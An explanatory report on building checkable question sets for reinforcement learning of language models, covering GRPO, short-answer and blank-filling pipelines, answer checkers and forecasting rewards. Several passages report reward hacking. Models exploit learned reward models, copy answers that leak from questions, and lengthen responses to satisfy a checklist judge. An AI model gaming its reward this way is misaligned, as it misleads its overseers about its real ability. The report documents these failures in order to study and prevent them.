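# Converting free-form text into checkable questions for reinforcement learning

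## Why ordinary text is turned into checkable questions

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a question several times, the program compares each attempt with a known answer or runs it against a test, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The method needs many such questions, which are plentiful in mathematics and programming but scarce in most other subjects. Since 2025 researchers have tried to address this shortage by making questions from textbooks, web pages and the text used to pretrain language models.

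### How the training works

The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released language models. Its RLVR training set held 29,946 prompts. Half were school and competition mathematics problems with known answers, and half were instructions with a constraint that a small program could check.

Suppose a model is asked "What is 17 × 24?", and the reference answer is 408. The model writes, say, eight separate attempts, called rollouts, each with some reasoning and a final answer. A checker extracts the final number from each rollout and returns a reward of 1 if it is 408 and 0 otherwise. An update then changes the model's parameters to make the rewarded rollouts more probable and the unrewarded ones less probable. Because the checker tests only the final answer, a rollout that reaches 408 through two mistakes that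 cancel out gets the same reward as one with sound reasoning.

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025), whose own method rewards a model for predicting text, write the general objective as

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim D,\; o\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\,[\,r(o,a)\,]$$

Here $D$ is the collection of questions $q$ with their reference answers $a$, $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $o$ is a rollout sampled from the model, and $r(o,a)$ is the reward the checker assigns. With a reward of 0 or 1, the objective is the model's average chance of answering correctly. Many implementations subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the model drifts from a fixed earlier version of itself. The formula is not specific to mathematics and can be used with any source of pairs $(q,a)$, provided that $r$ is trustworthy.

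### Why a unanimous group teaches nothing

The formula leaves open how to turn eight rewards into an update. The usual answer is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier algorithms trained a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how well an attempt should be expected to score. GRPO drops the second model and uses the average reward of the group as the yardstick. Each rollout $i$ receives an "advantage",

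$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of rollouts in the group. Every token (word or piece of a word) in the rollout gets the same advantage. A positive value makes the rollout more likely and a negative value makes it less likely.

For eight rollouts the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Correct rollouts | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
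|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 8 of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |

In the first and last rows, every reward equals the mean, so the formula gives zero divided by zero. Standard implementations set the advantage to zero in that case, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes. Only a group with some rollouts right and some wrong lets the algorithm compare the two. For right-or-wrong rewards, Bay and Yearick (2026) proved in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the update from one question, ignoring the KL penalty, equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by a contrast between the correct and incorrect rollouts. That contrast therefore gets the most weight when the group is evenly split and none when it is unanimous.

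When every answer in a group earns the same reward, plain GRPO gets no reward signal from the group, but if training includes a KL penalty, the penalty still changes the model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 mathematics questions that a small model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts, and found that the penalty dominated the updates. Some newer algorithms also get a signal from such groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes one that builds the signal from the model's uncertainty at each token.

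Whether a group contains both correct and incorrect answers is partly luck. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts will be all correct or all wrong with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight rollouts, that is under 1% when $p$ is 50%, about 43% when $p$ is 90%, and about 66% when $p$ is 5%. Larger groups help with hard questions, so *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) uses more rollouts on them, but no group size helps when $p$ is exactly 0 or 1.

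Real collections contain many questions that a model almost always or almost never answers correctly. Bay and Yearick studied Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model. At a group size of eight, a given group of answers would provide no signal for 44% of the problems. At 64, the figure would still be 17%. In the 64 recorded attempts at each problem, the model had answered about 11% of the problems correctly every time or incorrectly every time.

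*DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, adds a step called dynamic sampling. The trainer discards groups of answers to the same question that are all correct or all wrong, then samples more questions until the batch is full of mixed groups. Adding this step raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 42 to 50 points. The system already included several other changes, so the gain might be different without them.

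Mixed groups also do not guarantee learning. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) followed 156 questions on which a model made slow progress. Every question had a usable group in at least one of the five training runs, and 35 received at least as many usable steps as the average question in a set that the model did learn. A count of mixed groups measures the opportunity to learn from a question set and is best read as an upper limit on the set's value.

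### Why mathematics and code came first

The answer to a mathematics problem is often a single number, and a program either passes its tests or fails them, so a computer can check both. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) required final answers to mathematics problems in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could find them, and ran competition code against predefined test cases. Trained with these rewards and no worked examples of reasoning to imitate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME.

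The DeepSeek team chose not to use learned reward models, which are neural networks trained to score answers, for reasoning tasks. They had observed that large-scale training leads a model to exploit the weaknesses of such a network and get high scores without giving better answers, a failure known as reward hacking. For writing and similar tasks, they had no reliable rule for scoring answers, so they used human-annotated examples and ran reinforcement learning for only a few hundred steps. They described the lack of a reliable reward for such tasks as an open problem.

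Even in mathematics, developers had to change questions so that a program could check the answers. Answers can be fractions, roots or expressions, and a parser can mark a correct one wrong. The DAPO team therefore kept problems with whole-number answers, rewrote others to have them, and left out those they could not convert. For example, where the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, a language model changed the question to ask for $a+b+c$. A very simple rule could mark the resulting 17,000 problems.

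Selecting for answers that can be checked automatically also explains why some subjects have much more data than others. *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu et al.) describes existing RLVR data as confined to mathematics and code, because string matching and test cases were the available checkers. *Golden Goose* (Lu, Acuna et al., 2026) points out that dataset builders usually discard theorem proving and medical diagnostic reasoning, because the solutions are too long or too open for automatic marking. Much of the discarded material is expert work with the reasoning written out in full.

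### Why the existing questions run out

As a model masters its training questions, more of them produce only correct rollouts, leaving fewer to learn from. DAPO reports that the share of questions with every rollout correct kept rising during training.

The clearest measurement comes from Lu and colleagues, who examined ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already undergone more than 20,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning on Nvidia H100s. Its training mix had 136,000 examples from mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, but only about 25% of them still produced mixed groups of right and wrong answers. Another 1,100 chip-hours on the same mix raised the model's average score by 0.63 percentage points in mathematics and 0.13 in science.

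The problem appeared sooner in a stronger model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. When Lu and colleagues trained it with the same recipe, its mathematics average rose from 68.2 to 71.7 in the first 333 steps, then fell to 70.4 after another 156. The same model improved again when given new questions made from text, which suggests that the plateau came from the data rather than the training recipe.

The 25% figure comes from one small model and one data mix. The model had not learned all of the other three quarters, because the stale examples include questions it always failed as well as questions it always solved. A larger group of rollouts, or a better model, would make some of the failed questions useful again. Lu and colleagues were also proposing a new source of questions, which looks most valuable when the model is already heavily trained. Still, the direction of the result follows from the arithmetic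 of GRPO. A fixed set becomes less useful as the model improves on it, and mastered questions do not become useful again unless the model gets worse.

Writing new questions by hand is slow and expensive. Programs can generate unlimited logic puzzles and arithmetic problems, but a person has to design each type, and Lu and colleagues put the practical limit at hundreds of types. They also see no clear way to write such a generator for medicine or economics, though textbooks and web pages already cover those subjects.

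### Four routes from text to reward

Researchers have taken four main routes from a text to a reward:

- **A short-answer question.** A language model reads the text and writes a question with a brief answer that the text supports, and a checker compares the trained model's answer with it.
- **A multiple-choice question.** A language model takes a statement or a step of reasoning from the text as the right option and writes wrong options around it, so that the checker only has to compare letters.
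- **A prediction.** The trained model sees the beginning of the text, reasons about what comes next and commits itself to a continuation, which the checker compares with the real one.
- **The probability of the text.** The trained model writes out some reasoning, and the reward depends on how probable the real continuation becomes once that reasoning stands in front of it.

All four routes take the reference answer from the source text. A reward therefore shows that the model's answer agrees with the text, which may itself be wrong.

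### A short history

Researchers used texts as their own answer keys before RLVR. In a cloze test, which educational researchers devised in the 1950s, the reader fills in words deleted from a passage. Computer scientists adopted the format in the 2010s to produce reading-comprehension questions in bulk. The CNN/Daily Mail data set of 2015 paired news articles with their summary points and blanked out a name in each point. The Children's Book Test, from the same year, removed one word from a sentence and offered ten candidates. A program could mark the answers to both, and models learned from them by supervised training, with the correct word as the target.

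Later work collected existing questions and answers. One team extracted about 600,000 pairs from the Art of Problem Solving forum, where enthusiasts discuss olympiad mathematics. Another took 650,000 from nearly 12,000 university textbooks for a collection called MegaScience. Supervised training can use such pairs as they are, whether the answer is a number or a page-long proof, because the model learns by imitating the written answer token by token, and nobody has to grade its output. Much of the same material was unusable for reinforcement learning, which has to grade answers the model composes itself, possibly in quite different words.

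### An example passage

How much the choice of route matters depends on what a text contains. The following passage on the repeal of the Corn Laws is an example written for this report.

> In June 1846 the British Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had restricted grain imports and kept grain prices up since 1815. Most of the Conservative party voted against the repeal, so its leader, the prime minister Sir Robert Peel, needed opposition votes to pass it. The failure of the Irish potato crop in 1845 had hastened the decision because the duties made it harder to bring cheap grain into a country that was short of food. Historians disagree about how much the famine mattered. Some hold that Peel already supported free trade and used the crisis as an opportunity to act, while others give more weight to the campaign of the Anti-Corn Law League. The repeal split the Conservatives, and Peel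 was out of office within days. A leader who means to reverse a central promise of his party should therefore win over its members before a crisis forces him to act.

The date and the prime minister's name each have one short answer that a string comparison could check. The causal explanation about the potato crop can be worded correctly in many ways. The passage describes a dispute over how much the famine mattered but does not settle it. The closing advice is an inference from a single case, and a reader could accept all the preceding facts and still reject it.

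## Writing short-answer questions from documents

Writing short-answer questions is the most direct way to get rewards from a text. In *Webscale-RL*, Cen, Chen and colleagues (2025) made 1.2 million such questions from about a million documents. They wanted reinforcement learning data as varied as pretraining text. About 900,000 of the questions come from general web pages and Wikipedia, and the other 300,000 from collections of mathematics and code.

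### From a document to a question

The pipeline first removes obviously poor documents with simple rules. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, then filters the rest, rejecting pages that are mostly menus, headers and footers, as well as fragments that lack the context needed to confirm an answer. The passage on the Corn Laws would pass because it dates the events and names the people involved. Its sentence "The repeal split the Conservatives, and Peel was out of office within days" would probably fail on its own because a reader could not tell what Parliament had repealed or when.

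A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, then labels the document with a domain, such as commerce or healthcare, and lists up to three kinds of reader who might be interested in it, which Cen and colleagues call personas. For the Corn Laws passage, the domain might be social science and the personas a history student, an agricultural economist and a political adviser. The question writer sees sample questions chosen by domain and writes a separate question for each persona, which makes it less likely that every question is about the document's most obvious fact.

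GPT-4.1 next writes a question and answer from each persona's point of view. Both have to come entirely from the document. The model in training will never see that document, so the question also has to supply whatever context a reader needs. The three personas might lead to these questions:

- **History student:** Which British prime minister relied on opposition votes to repeal the Corn Laws in 1846? (Sir Robert Peel)
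- **Agricultural economist:** The failure of which Irish crop in 1845 hastened the repeal of Britain's Corn Laws? (The potato)
- **Political adviser:** Which British party split over the repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846? (The Conservatives)

Each question names the Corn Laws and gives a date, because "Which party split over the repeal?" makes sense only beside the passage.

The most important instruction for reinforcement learning is to ask only for short answers, such as a number, a date, a name or a brief phrase. Short answers leave the checker little to compare, and they make the questions easier to write. To produce "Sir Robert Peel", GPT-4.1 only has to find a name in the passage, whereas to explain the repeal in full it would have to compose an argument and get every step right. Cen and colleagues therefore expect to depend less on a strong question writer than projects in which a teacher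 model has to solve each problem. The drawback is that the instruction favours questions about names and dates. The political adviser would presumably care most about the closing advice on winning over a party, which does not fit into a short phrase.

The instruction does not always produce questions that have a single answer and are hard to guess. Cen and colleagues give two examples made from a Wikipedia article on Alterna Bank, a Canadian online bank. In the first, a financial analyst asks whether the bank belongs to the national deposit insurance scheme. The answer is yes, which a model could guess. In the second, a commerce student asks what is notable about how customers reach their accounts. The reference answer is a whole sentence about access through branches, but someone who knew the bank well might reasonably name a different feature.

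### Checking for grounding and leakage

GPT-4.1-mini compares each question and answer with the document. It rejects the pair if the document does not support the answer (the grounding check) or if the question gives the answer away (the leakage check).

The grounding check tests answers only against the document, so it can reject true answers and accept false ones. Suppose GPT-4.1 generated the question "Who succeeded Peel as prime minister?" with the answer "Lord John Russell". The answer is correct, but the pair should fail because the passage never mentions Russell. If the passage had misdated the repeal to 1847, a question with the answer "1847" should pass.

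Short-answer questions are at particular risk of leaking the answer because they have to include their own context. For example, "Which party split when Peel's fellow Conservatives divided over the Corn Laws?" contains its own answer. A model can get the full reward by copying "Conservatives" without knowing anything about the 1846 split. GRPO reinforces this copying when only some of the rollouts in a group do it. If every rollout does it, the rewards are all equal and the question provides no training signal.

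Finally, Cen and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the benchmarks they planned to use. For example, if a benchmark also included a question about which prime minister repealed the Corn Laws, this step should remove the history student's question. It might miss a differently worded question about the same fact.

The pipeline does not measure difficulty, so some questions may be too easy or too hard to draw both right and wrong answers, even across the 16 rollouts per question that Cen and colleagues sampled in training. The reward can make a model more reliable at recalling or working out an answer it already reaches sometimes, but it cannot supply a fact the model never produces.

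### What training on the questions achieved

Cen and colleagues tested the questions on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba. They first fine-tuned it on 10,000 questions from the same pipeline, to which GPT-4.1 had added short written reasoning. This taught the model to answer in the expected form. They then ran GRPO on 150,000 other questions. A judge model gave a reward of 1 if the answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise.

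For comparison, they continued pretraining other copies of Qwen2.5-3B on the source documents, then fine-tuned them in the same way. One copy trained on the unaltered documents, and three on versions that different methods had selected or cleaned. The best of these was Generative Data Refinement (GDR), which used GPT-4.1 to remove the uninformative parts of each document.

| Benchmark | Content | Qwen2.5-3B | GDR | Webscale-RL |
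|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | 37.8 | 39.9 | 43.7 |
| BIG-Bench | Varied reasoning tasks | 41.2 | 46.0 | 48.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 20.8 | 20.8 | 23.2 |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 47.6 | 44.4 | 58.0 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 74.2 | 77.4 | 78.5 |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 54.6 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| EvalPlus | Python programs, stricter tests | 57.3 | 57.6 | 57.8 |
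| Average | | 47.6 | 48.7 | 52.1 |

The average rose by 4.5 points, and a third of that rise comes from MATH500 alone. Without MATH500, the lead over GDR shrinks from 3.4 points to about 1.6. This reliance on a mathematics benchmark is a little awkward for a method meant to take reinforcement learning beyond mathematics, although the 5.9-point gain on MMLU-Pro suggests that the method also helped in other subjects. The GPQA Diamond scores mean little, because all three are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In programming, the gains were half a point or less. Cen and colleagues blame the shortage of code in their sources. About 100,000 of the 1.2 million questions came from code.

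The comparison also lacks a model that had only the warm-up. The GDR model had the same warm-up and improved by only 1.1 points overall, but its pretraining may have done some harm, since its MATH500 score fell. It is therefore unclear how much of the 4.5 points came from the 10,000 worked examples. Cen and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning matched continued pretraining with about a hundredth of the tokens, but they counted the tokens in the source documents instead of those processed in training.

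### Other sources of questions and answers

Other teams have used their source texts differently. Ma and colleagues collected questions that people had already answered online into a data set called WebInstruct-verified. *NaturalReasoning* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) generated questions meant to require reasoning, with reference answers. *BioAlchemy* (Hsu, Gökdemir and colleagues, 2026) used biology research papers. *Knowledge-to-Verification* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had a model extract facts from specialist texts, then blanked out part of each fact. The textbook questions in MegaScience are another large collection.

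| Data set | Source text | Where the answer comes from | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webscale-RL | Web pages, Wikipedia, mathematics, code | A fact that a model finds in the document | 1.2 million questions |
| WebInstruct-verified | Educational and question-and-answer sites | A person who answered on the site | 230,000 questions |
| NaturalReasoning | Pretraining corpora | A language model | 2.8 million questions |
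| MegaScience textbook questions | University textbooks | The textbook | About 650,000 questions |
| BioAlchemy | 77,700 biology papers | A finding in the paper, usually offered as one of several options | 345,000 questions |
| Knowledge-to-Verification | Texts on agriculture, law and medicine | The name of a thing mentioned in the text | Questions from about 82 megabytes of text |

### Keeping answers that people wrote

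Ma and colleagues began with WebInstruct, a collection of about 5 million entries from sites such as Stack Exchange. They went back to the original web pages and dropped every question without a clearly identifiable human answer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then selected about a million questions with short answers that a checker could verify. The team also removed mathematics problems below university level, because mathematics would otherwise have dominated the set.

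Ma and colleagues then tested the difficulty of the remaining questions, a step that Webscale-RL lacks. A faster model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, attempted each question eight times. They dropped the questions it always got right as too easy and those it always got wrong as probably broken. This left only 230,000 questions, under 5% of the original entries. The test resembles a GRPO group of eight, but it measures difficulty for Gemini, and a question that Gemini answers correctly in two of eight attempts may be far too hard for a much smaller model. The test also cannot distinguish a broken question from a sound one that is too hard for Gemini, so it may remove some of the best questions.

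Ma and colleagues trained base models of 4 to 14 billion parameters with GRPO, without a supervised warm-up, and checked answers with a small model trained for that purpose. A correct answer earned 1 point, less a penalty of up to half a point if its length differed from that of the reference answer. A response with no recognisable final answer lost half a point. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 47.7 to 58.9 and Qwen2.5-14B from 53.3 to 66.6.

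They also trained both models on the mathematics questions alone, which gives some idea of what the other subjects contributed.

| Model and training questions | MMLU-Pro | SuperGPQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 47.7 | 26.7 | 34.7 |
| 7B, mathematics only | 56.9 | 29.8 | 49.1 |
| 7B, all subjects | 58.9 | 34.2 | 48.5 |
| 14B, before training | 53.3 | 30.7 | 37.0 |
| 14B, mathematics only | 64.8 | 35.6 | 48.6 |
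| 14B, all subjects | 66.6 | 39.5 | 53.9 |

Mathematics questions alone produced more than 80% of the improvement on MMLU-Pro. On SuperGPQA, which covers 285 graduate-level disciplines, they produced about 40% of the improvement for the 7B model and 56% for the 14B model. The wider set of questions seems to help, especially on specialist subjects, but an improvement on a general benchmark is weak evidence that a model has learned from general questions.

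### Large collections made for imitation

NaturalReasoning is the largest of these data sets, at 2.8 million questions, although Cen and colleagues list it at 1.1 million. Its subjects include physics, computer science, economics and the social sciences. Yuan, Yu and colleagues tested it mainly by distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions. They report that the questions transferred reasoning ability effectively. They also used the set for self-training, scoring each response with a separate reward model or the model itself rather than by matching it to a short reference answer.

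MegaScience's textbook questions are also mostly material for supervised training. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the biology questions from MegaScience and NaturalReasoning, about 50,000 from each. Before training, the model averaged 33.7% on five biology benchmarks. Training on the MegaScience questions raised the average to 36.3%, while training on the NaturalReasoning questions left it almost unchanged at 33.5%. Hsu and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning with either set because they found the questions hard to convert into a form with checkable answers.

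### Questions from biology papers

Hsu and colleagues at the University of Chicago and Argonne National Laboratory made their own questions from papers in microbiology, genetics, computational biology and related fields. Most of the questions are multiple-choice, so a program can mark them by exact match.

Hsu and colleagues were mainly concerned with the choice of topics. They compared existing biology questions with research from 2020 to 2024, using the subject headings that the US National Library of Medicine assigns to papers. Computational biology accounted for 45% of the papers but 0.6% of MegaScience's biology questions, while botany accounted for 0.6% of the papers and 16% of the questions. Textbooks cover what students are taught, which can be very different from what researchers currently study. Hsu and colleagues therefore removed questions on overrepresented topics until the mix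 was closer to that of recent papers.

One experiment trained Qwen3-8B on samples of 50,000 questions that matched the research literature to different degrees. The model trained on the closest match scored 41.8% on average, and those trained on the three looser matches scored between 39.4% and 40.4%. The experiment didn't include a random sample of the full set, so it is unclear whether matching topics helps at all.

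After training on 150,000 questions, average accuracy rose from 33.7% to 42.8%. The biggest gain was on the biology part of GPQA Diamond, where accuracy rose from 43% to 62%. That part has only 19 questions, so the gain amounts to about four more correct answers, yet it accounts for more than 40% of the rise in the average. The rise from 8.4% to 22.3% on SeqQA, a test of working with DNA and protein sequences, is better evidence that training helped. Accuracy on PubMedQA, which tests understanding of research abstracts, fell slightly.

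Hsu and colleagues also used the same questions for supervised training and GRPO. Supervised training on 50,000 questions, with solutions written by a 70-billion-parameter model, brought the average score to 36.2%, while GRPO brought it to 40.4%.

### Blanks made from extracted facts

In Knowledge-to-Verification, a model first breaks the text into entities and the relations between them. The entities are things such as people, crops, laws and diseases. The model links them into a graph, from which a program draws chains of three entities joined by two relations. From the Corn Laws passage it might draw this chain:

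> failure of the Irish potato crop → hastened → repeal of the Corn Laws → split → Conservative party

The program hides one entity at random, and the model writes the rest as a sentence with a blank: "The failure of the Irish potato crop hastened the repeal of the Corn Laws, which split the ____." The hidden name is the answer, so a simple rule can check responses against it. The sentence includes two relations, which give the reader more to reason from than one would. But the rule requires the expected name, so it could reject "Tories" if the hidden name is "Conservative Party."

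The questions can be no better than the extracted facts. Yuan, Wang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B assess the facts extracted from 1,000 pieces of text, and it rated 73% of the entities and 81% of the relations as accurate. The same model had extracted the facts, so these figures may be too high. The process took 282 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, most of them spent building the graph.

The source texts were small, with 38 megabytes on rice, 21 on law and 24 on medicine. Yuan, Wang and colleagues used the DAPO algorithm to train models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on the resulting questions. The trained version of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 78.1% on agriculture, 68.5% on law and 83.0% on medicine. Synthetic Data RL, the strongest of four rival methods for making questions from the same texts, reached 74.9%, 65.5% and 79.5%.

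Part of this lead comes from a second reward. For each question, a model wrote a checklist of what good reasoning should contain, and a judge model marked each rollout against it. A rollout earned 6 points for a correct answer and, only then, up to 1 more for its reasoning. When Yuan, Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model without the reasoning reward, its score on the LawBench legal test fell from 43.3% to 38.0%, almost level with Synthetic Data RL at 37.9%. On the main agriculture and medicine tests, training on the blanks alone still led by about two points.

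Removing the answer reward did far more damage. Longer responses satisfied more items on the checklist, so the model learned to write longer ones, until the training run ran out of memory after about 500 steps. Training was stable with the fixed answer in place.

Supervised training alone on the blanks and their answers also worked badly. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 54% on the medical test, compared with 78% after reinforcement learning. An answer that is only a name gives a model little to imitate, whereas reinforcement learning lets it find its own reasoning. Whether reinforcement learning works depends on the starting model, though. It failed on the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, which tended to answer too early or fall into loops.

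### Questions about events that had not yet happened

The questions so far ask for something that a document already contains. With dated news, a model can also read a report of an event and write a question that someone could have asked beforehand, with the event determining the answer.

In May 1846, a forecaster could have asked who would be Britain's prime minister at the end of July. A July newspaper would have given the answer, Lord John Russell. A model trained today has Russell's appointment in its training text, so the question tests its memory. If the event happened after the model's training ended, the model cannot recall the outcome and has to estimate it from earlier evidence.

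Forecasting data sets of this kind are older than RLVR. *ForecastQA* (2020) contained yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions about news events, and models could consult only articles from before each question's date. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues produced questions with free-form answers on a much larger scale and used them for reinforcement learning. They wanted to avoid the yes-or-no questions common on prediction markets, because a model with faulty reasoning can still guess those correctly half the time.

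DeepSeek-V3 wrote three questions from each of 248,321 articles that five news outlets had published between June 2023 and April 2025. Each question came with some background and a rule for settling the answer. The answer had to appear word for word in the article and was usually a name or a place. A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, checked the questions and chose the best one from each article.

| Stage | Questions left |
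|---|---|
| First drafts | 744,963 |
| Article clearly settles the answer | 295,274 |
| Best question from each article | 157,260 |
| Leaked answers repaired or removed | 150,500 |
| Numerical answers removed | 62,279 |
| Events before 2024 removed | 52,183 |

Over 40% of the questions chosen as the best contained the answer outright, even though DeepSeek-V3 had been told to avoid this. Llama 4 Maverick rewrote the passages that revealed the answer, and a simple text search caught most of the remaining cases. To test whether the finished questions were grounded in their source articles, Chandak and colleagues gave both to another model, which answered 95% of the questions correctly.

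Questions that leak their answers can also harm training. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B became worse at forecasting after training on 30,000 unfiltered questions, perhaps because it had learned to look for the answer in the question. It improved after training on 30,000 questions with the leaks removed. Training on 10,000 questions with all the filters applied produced an even better model, but these questions came from a single outlet, *Forbes*, so the difference may not be due entirely to filtering.

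### Rewarding an honest forecast

A forecast can be well reasoned and still turn out wrong, so a plain right-or-wrong reward is noisier here than it is for a question about a document. Chandak and colleagues asked the model for an answer and a probability $q$ that the answer was correct, and scored the two together:

$$S = \begin{cases} 1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right} \\ -q^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}$$

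If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the average score is $2pq - q^2$, which is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$. The model therefore does best by stating its true confidence, which gives an average score of $p^2$.

The average score, $p^2$, is tiny for hard questions. A guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.01 on average, barely more than the zero for answering "Unknown" with no confidence. A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" to about 40% of the questions. Chandak and colleagues added a full point for a correct answer, which raised the average score for the 10% guess to 0.11. The share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point does not depend on the stated confidence $q$, so the model still does best by reporting its confidence honestly.

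Rewarding only correct answers also failed, because the model became so overconfident that it scored worse than it would have by always stating a probability of zero. Under GRPO, the combined reward can also provide a signal when all eight answers in a group are wrong, because wrong answers with different stated probabilities earn different rewards.

Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the full set and 2,000 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They gave the model passages from news articles dated at least a month before each event was settled. They tested it on 302 questions, taken from different outlets, about events between May and August 2025. It did better on the probability score $S$ than GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model about 15 times its size. It also named the right outcome more often than the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, although several other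 large models were more accurate. Its stated confidence also became more reliable on general science and knowledge tests that it had not trained on.

Dates cause problems that ordinary document questions do not have. Newspapers sometimes report an event weeks late, so an earlier article may already contain the answer. For the test questions, Chandak and colleagues had a model with web search look for the earliest date on which the answer was known, and dropped many questions as a result. They considered this search too expensive for the training set.

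Forecasting questions also go out of date once a newer model's training text covers the events, because they then test its memory rather than its ability to forecast. For *AlphaBet* (2026), a project on training forecasting agents, researchers made 52,183 new questions in the same style about events between August 2025 and February 2026.

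## Checking a free answer against the reference answer

A model can word even a short answer in several ways. Suppose a question writer made this question from the Corn Laws passage:

> How long had Britain's Corn Laws been in force when Parliament repealed them in June 1846? (31 years)

A model might answer "31 years", "thirty-one years" or "372 months", and all three are right. The checker has to accept such variants without accepting wrong answers.

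### From string matching to judge models

The strictest checker is an exact string match. It accepts an answer only if its characters match the reference answer, usually ignoring capitalization and punctuation.

A mathematical parser, such as the open-source Math-Verify, turns both answers into numbers or formulas and tests whether they are equal. It can match 1/2 with 0.5. A simple parser may drop the unit from "31 years".

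A small trained checker is a language model fine-tuned to compare a free answer with the reference answer. Its input also includes the question, which helps it tell which differences matter. A general judge model does the same job from written instructions and is usually much larger.

Typical versions of the four would probably treat answers to the Corn Laws question as follows.

| Answer | Exact match | Simple parser | Small trained checker | General judge model |
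|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirty-one years (paraphrase) | Rejects | Rejects unless it reads number words | Accepts | Accepts |
| 372 months (other unit) | Rejects | Rejects | May get the conversion wrong | Accepts |
| 31 months (wrong unit) | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| More than 30 years (partial answer) | Rejects | Rejects | Hard to predict | Depends on the instructions |
| 31 years, from 1815 to 1846 (extra detail) | Rejects | Depends on which number it reads | Accepts | Accepts |
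| 31 years, from 1805 to 1836 (wrong extra detail) | Rejects | Depends on which number it reads | May overlook the dates | Depends on the instructions |

"More than 30 years" is true but less precise than the reference answer, and a reward of 0 or 1 can't give partial credit. A developer has to decide whether to accept such answers and put that standard into the instructions or the training examples. Developers can also change the questions. For *UloRL*, a training system from Tencent, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) replaced rules with a language-model checker, but they also removed multi-part questions and simplified the reference answers.

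### General-Reasoner's trained checker

For General-Reasoner, Ma and colleagues needed to check answers in subjects from physics to finance. They considered Gemini 2.0 capable of this but too expensive for large-scale reinforcement learning, so they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate its verdicts.

Ma and colleagues made the training data in two steps. Gemini first solved each question and gave a short answer. It then compared that answer with the reference answer, writing out its reasoning and a verdict of equal or not equal. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to produce the same reasoning and verdict from the question and the two answers.

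During reinforcement learning, a program extracts the short answer from each rollout and passes only that answer to the checker. The reasoning before the answer therefore cannot affect the verdict, even if it is persuasive or faulty.

Ma and colleagues show three correct answers that their rule-based checker rejected and their trained checker accepted. The first gave the equations of a line without writing "x =", "y =" and "z =". The second put two vapour pressures in a full sentence and gave one of them as 26.32 where the reference had 26.3. The third gave an amount of work in newton-metres where the reference used joules, which are the same unit.

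Of 50,000 answers that Gemini had judged correct, the trained checker accepted 78.7% and the rules, which used Math-Verify, accepted 22.2%. The rules did worst on lists and strings of text, and they also failed on some multiple-choice questions when the model wrote out an option instead of giving its letter. The difference between the two checkers was largest in subjects such as physics and engineering and smaller in economics, where more of the answers were multiple-choice.

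This test measures only how often a checker rejects a correct answer, so a checker that accepted everything would score 100%. Gemini supplied both the training and test verdicts, so the figures measure how well the small model copies Gemini, including any mistakes Gemini makes.

The effect on training was much smaller than the difference in agreement. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for 120 steps with each checker.

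| Benchmark | Rules | Trained checker |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 58.1 | 60.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 37.9 | 39.4 |
| SuperGPQA | 30.1 | 30.5 |
| Mathematics | 50.0 | 50.4 |

The model started at 51.6 on MMLU-Pro, so the rules alone produced about three quarters of the improvement. The 1.5 points on GPQA Diamond amount to three questions. However, the MMLU-Pro score levelled off after about 60 steps with the rules but was still improving with the trained checker, so a longer run might have shown a larger difference.

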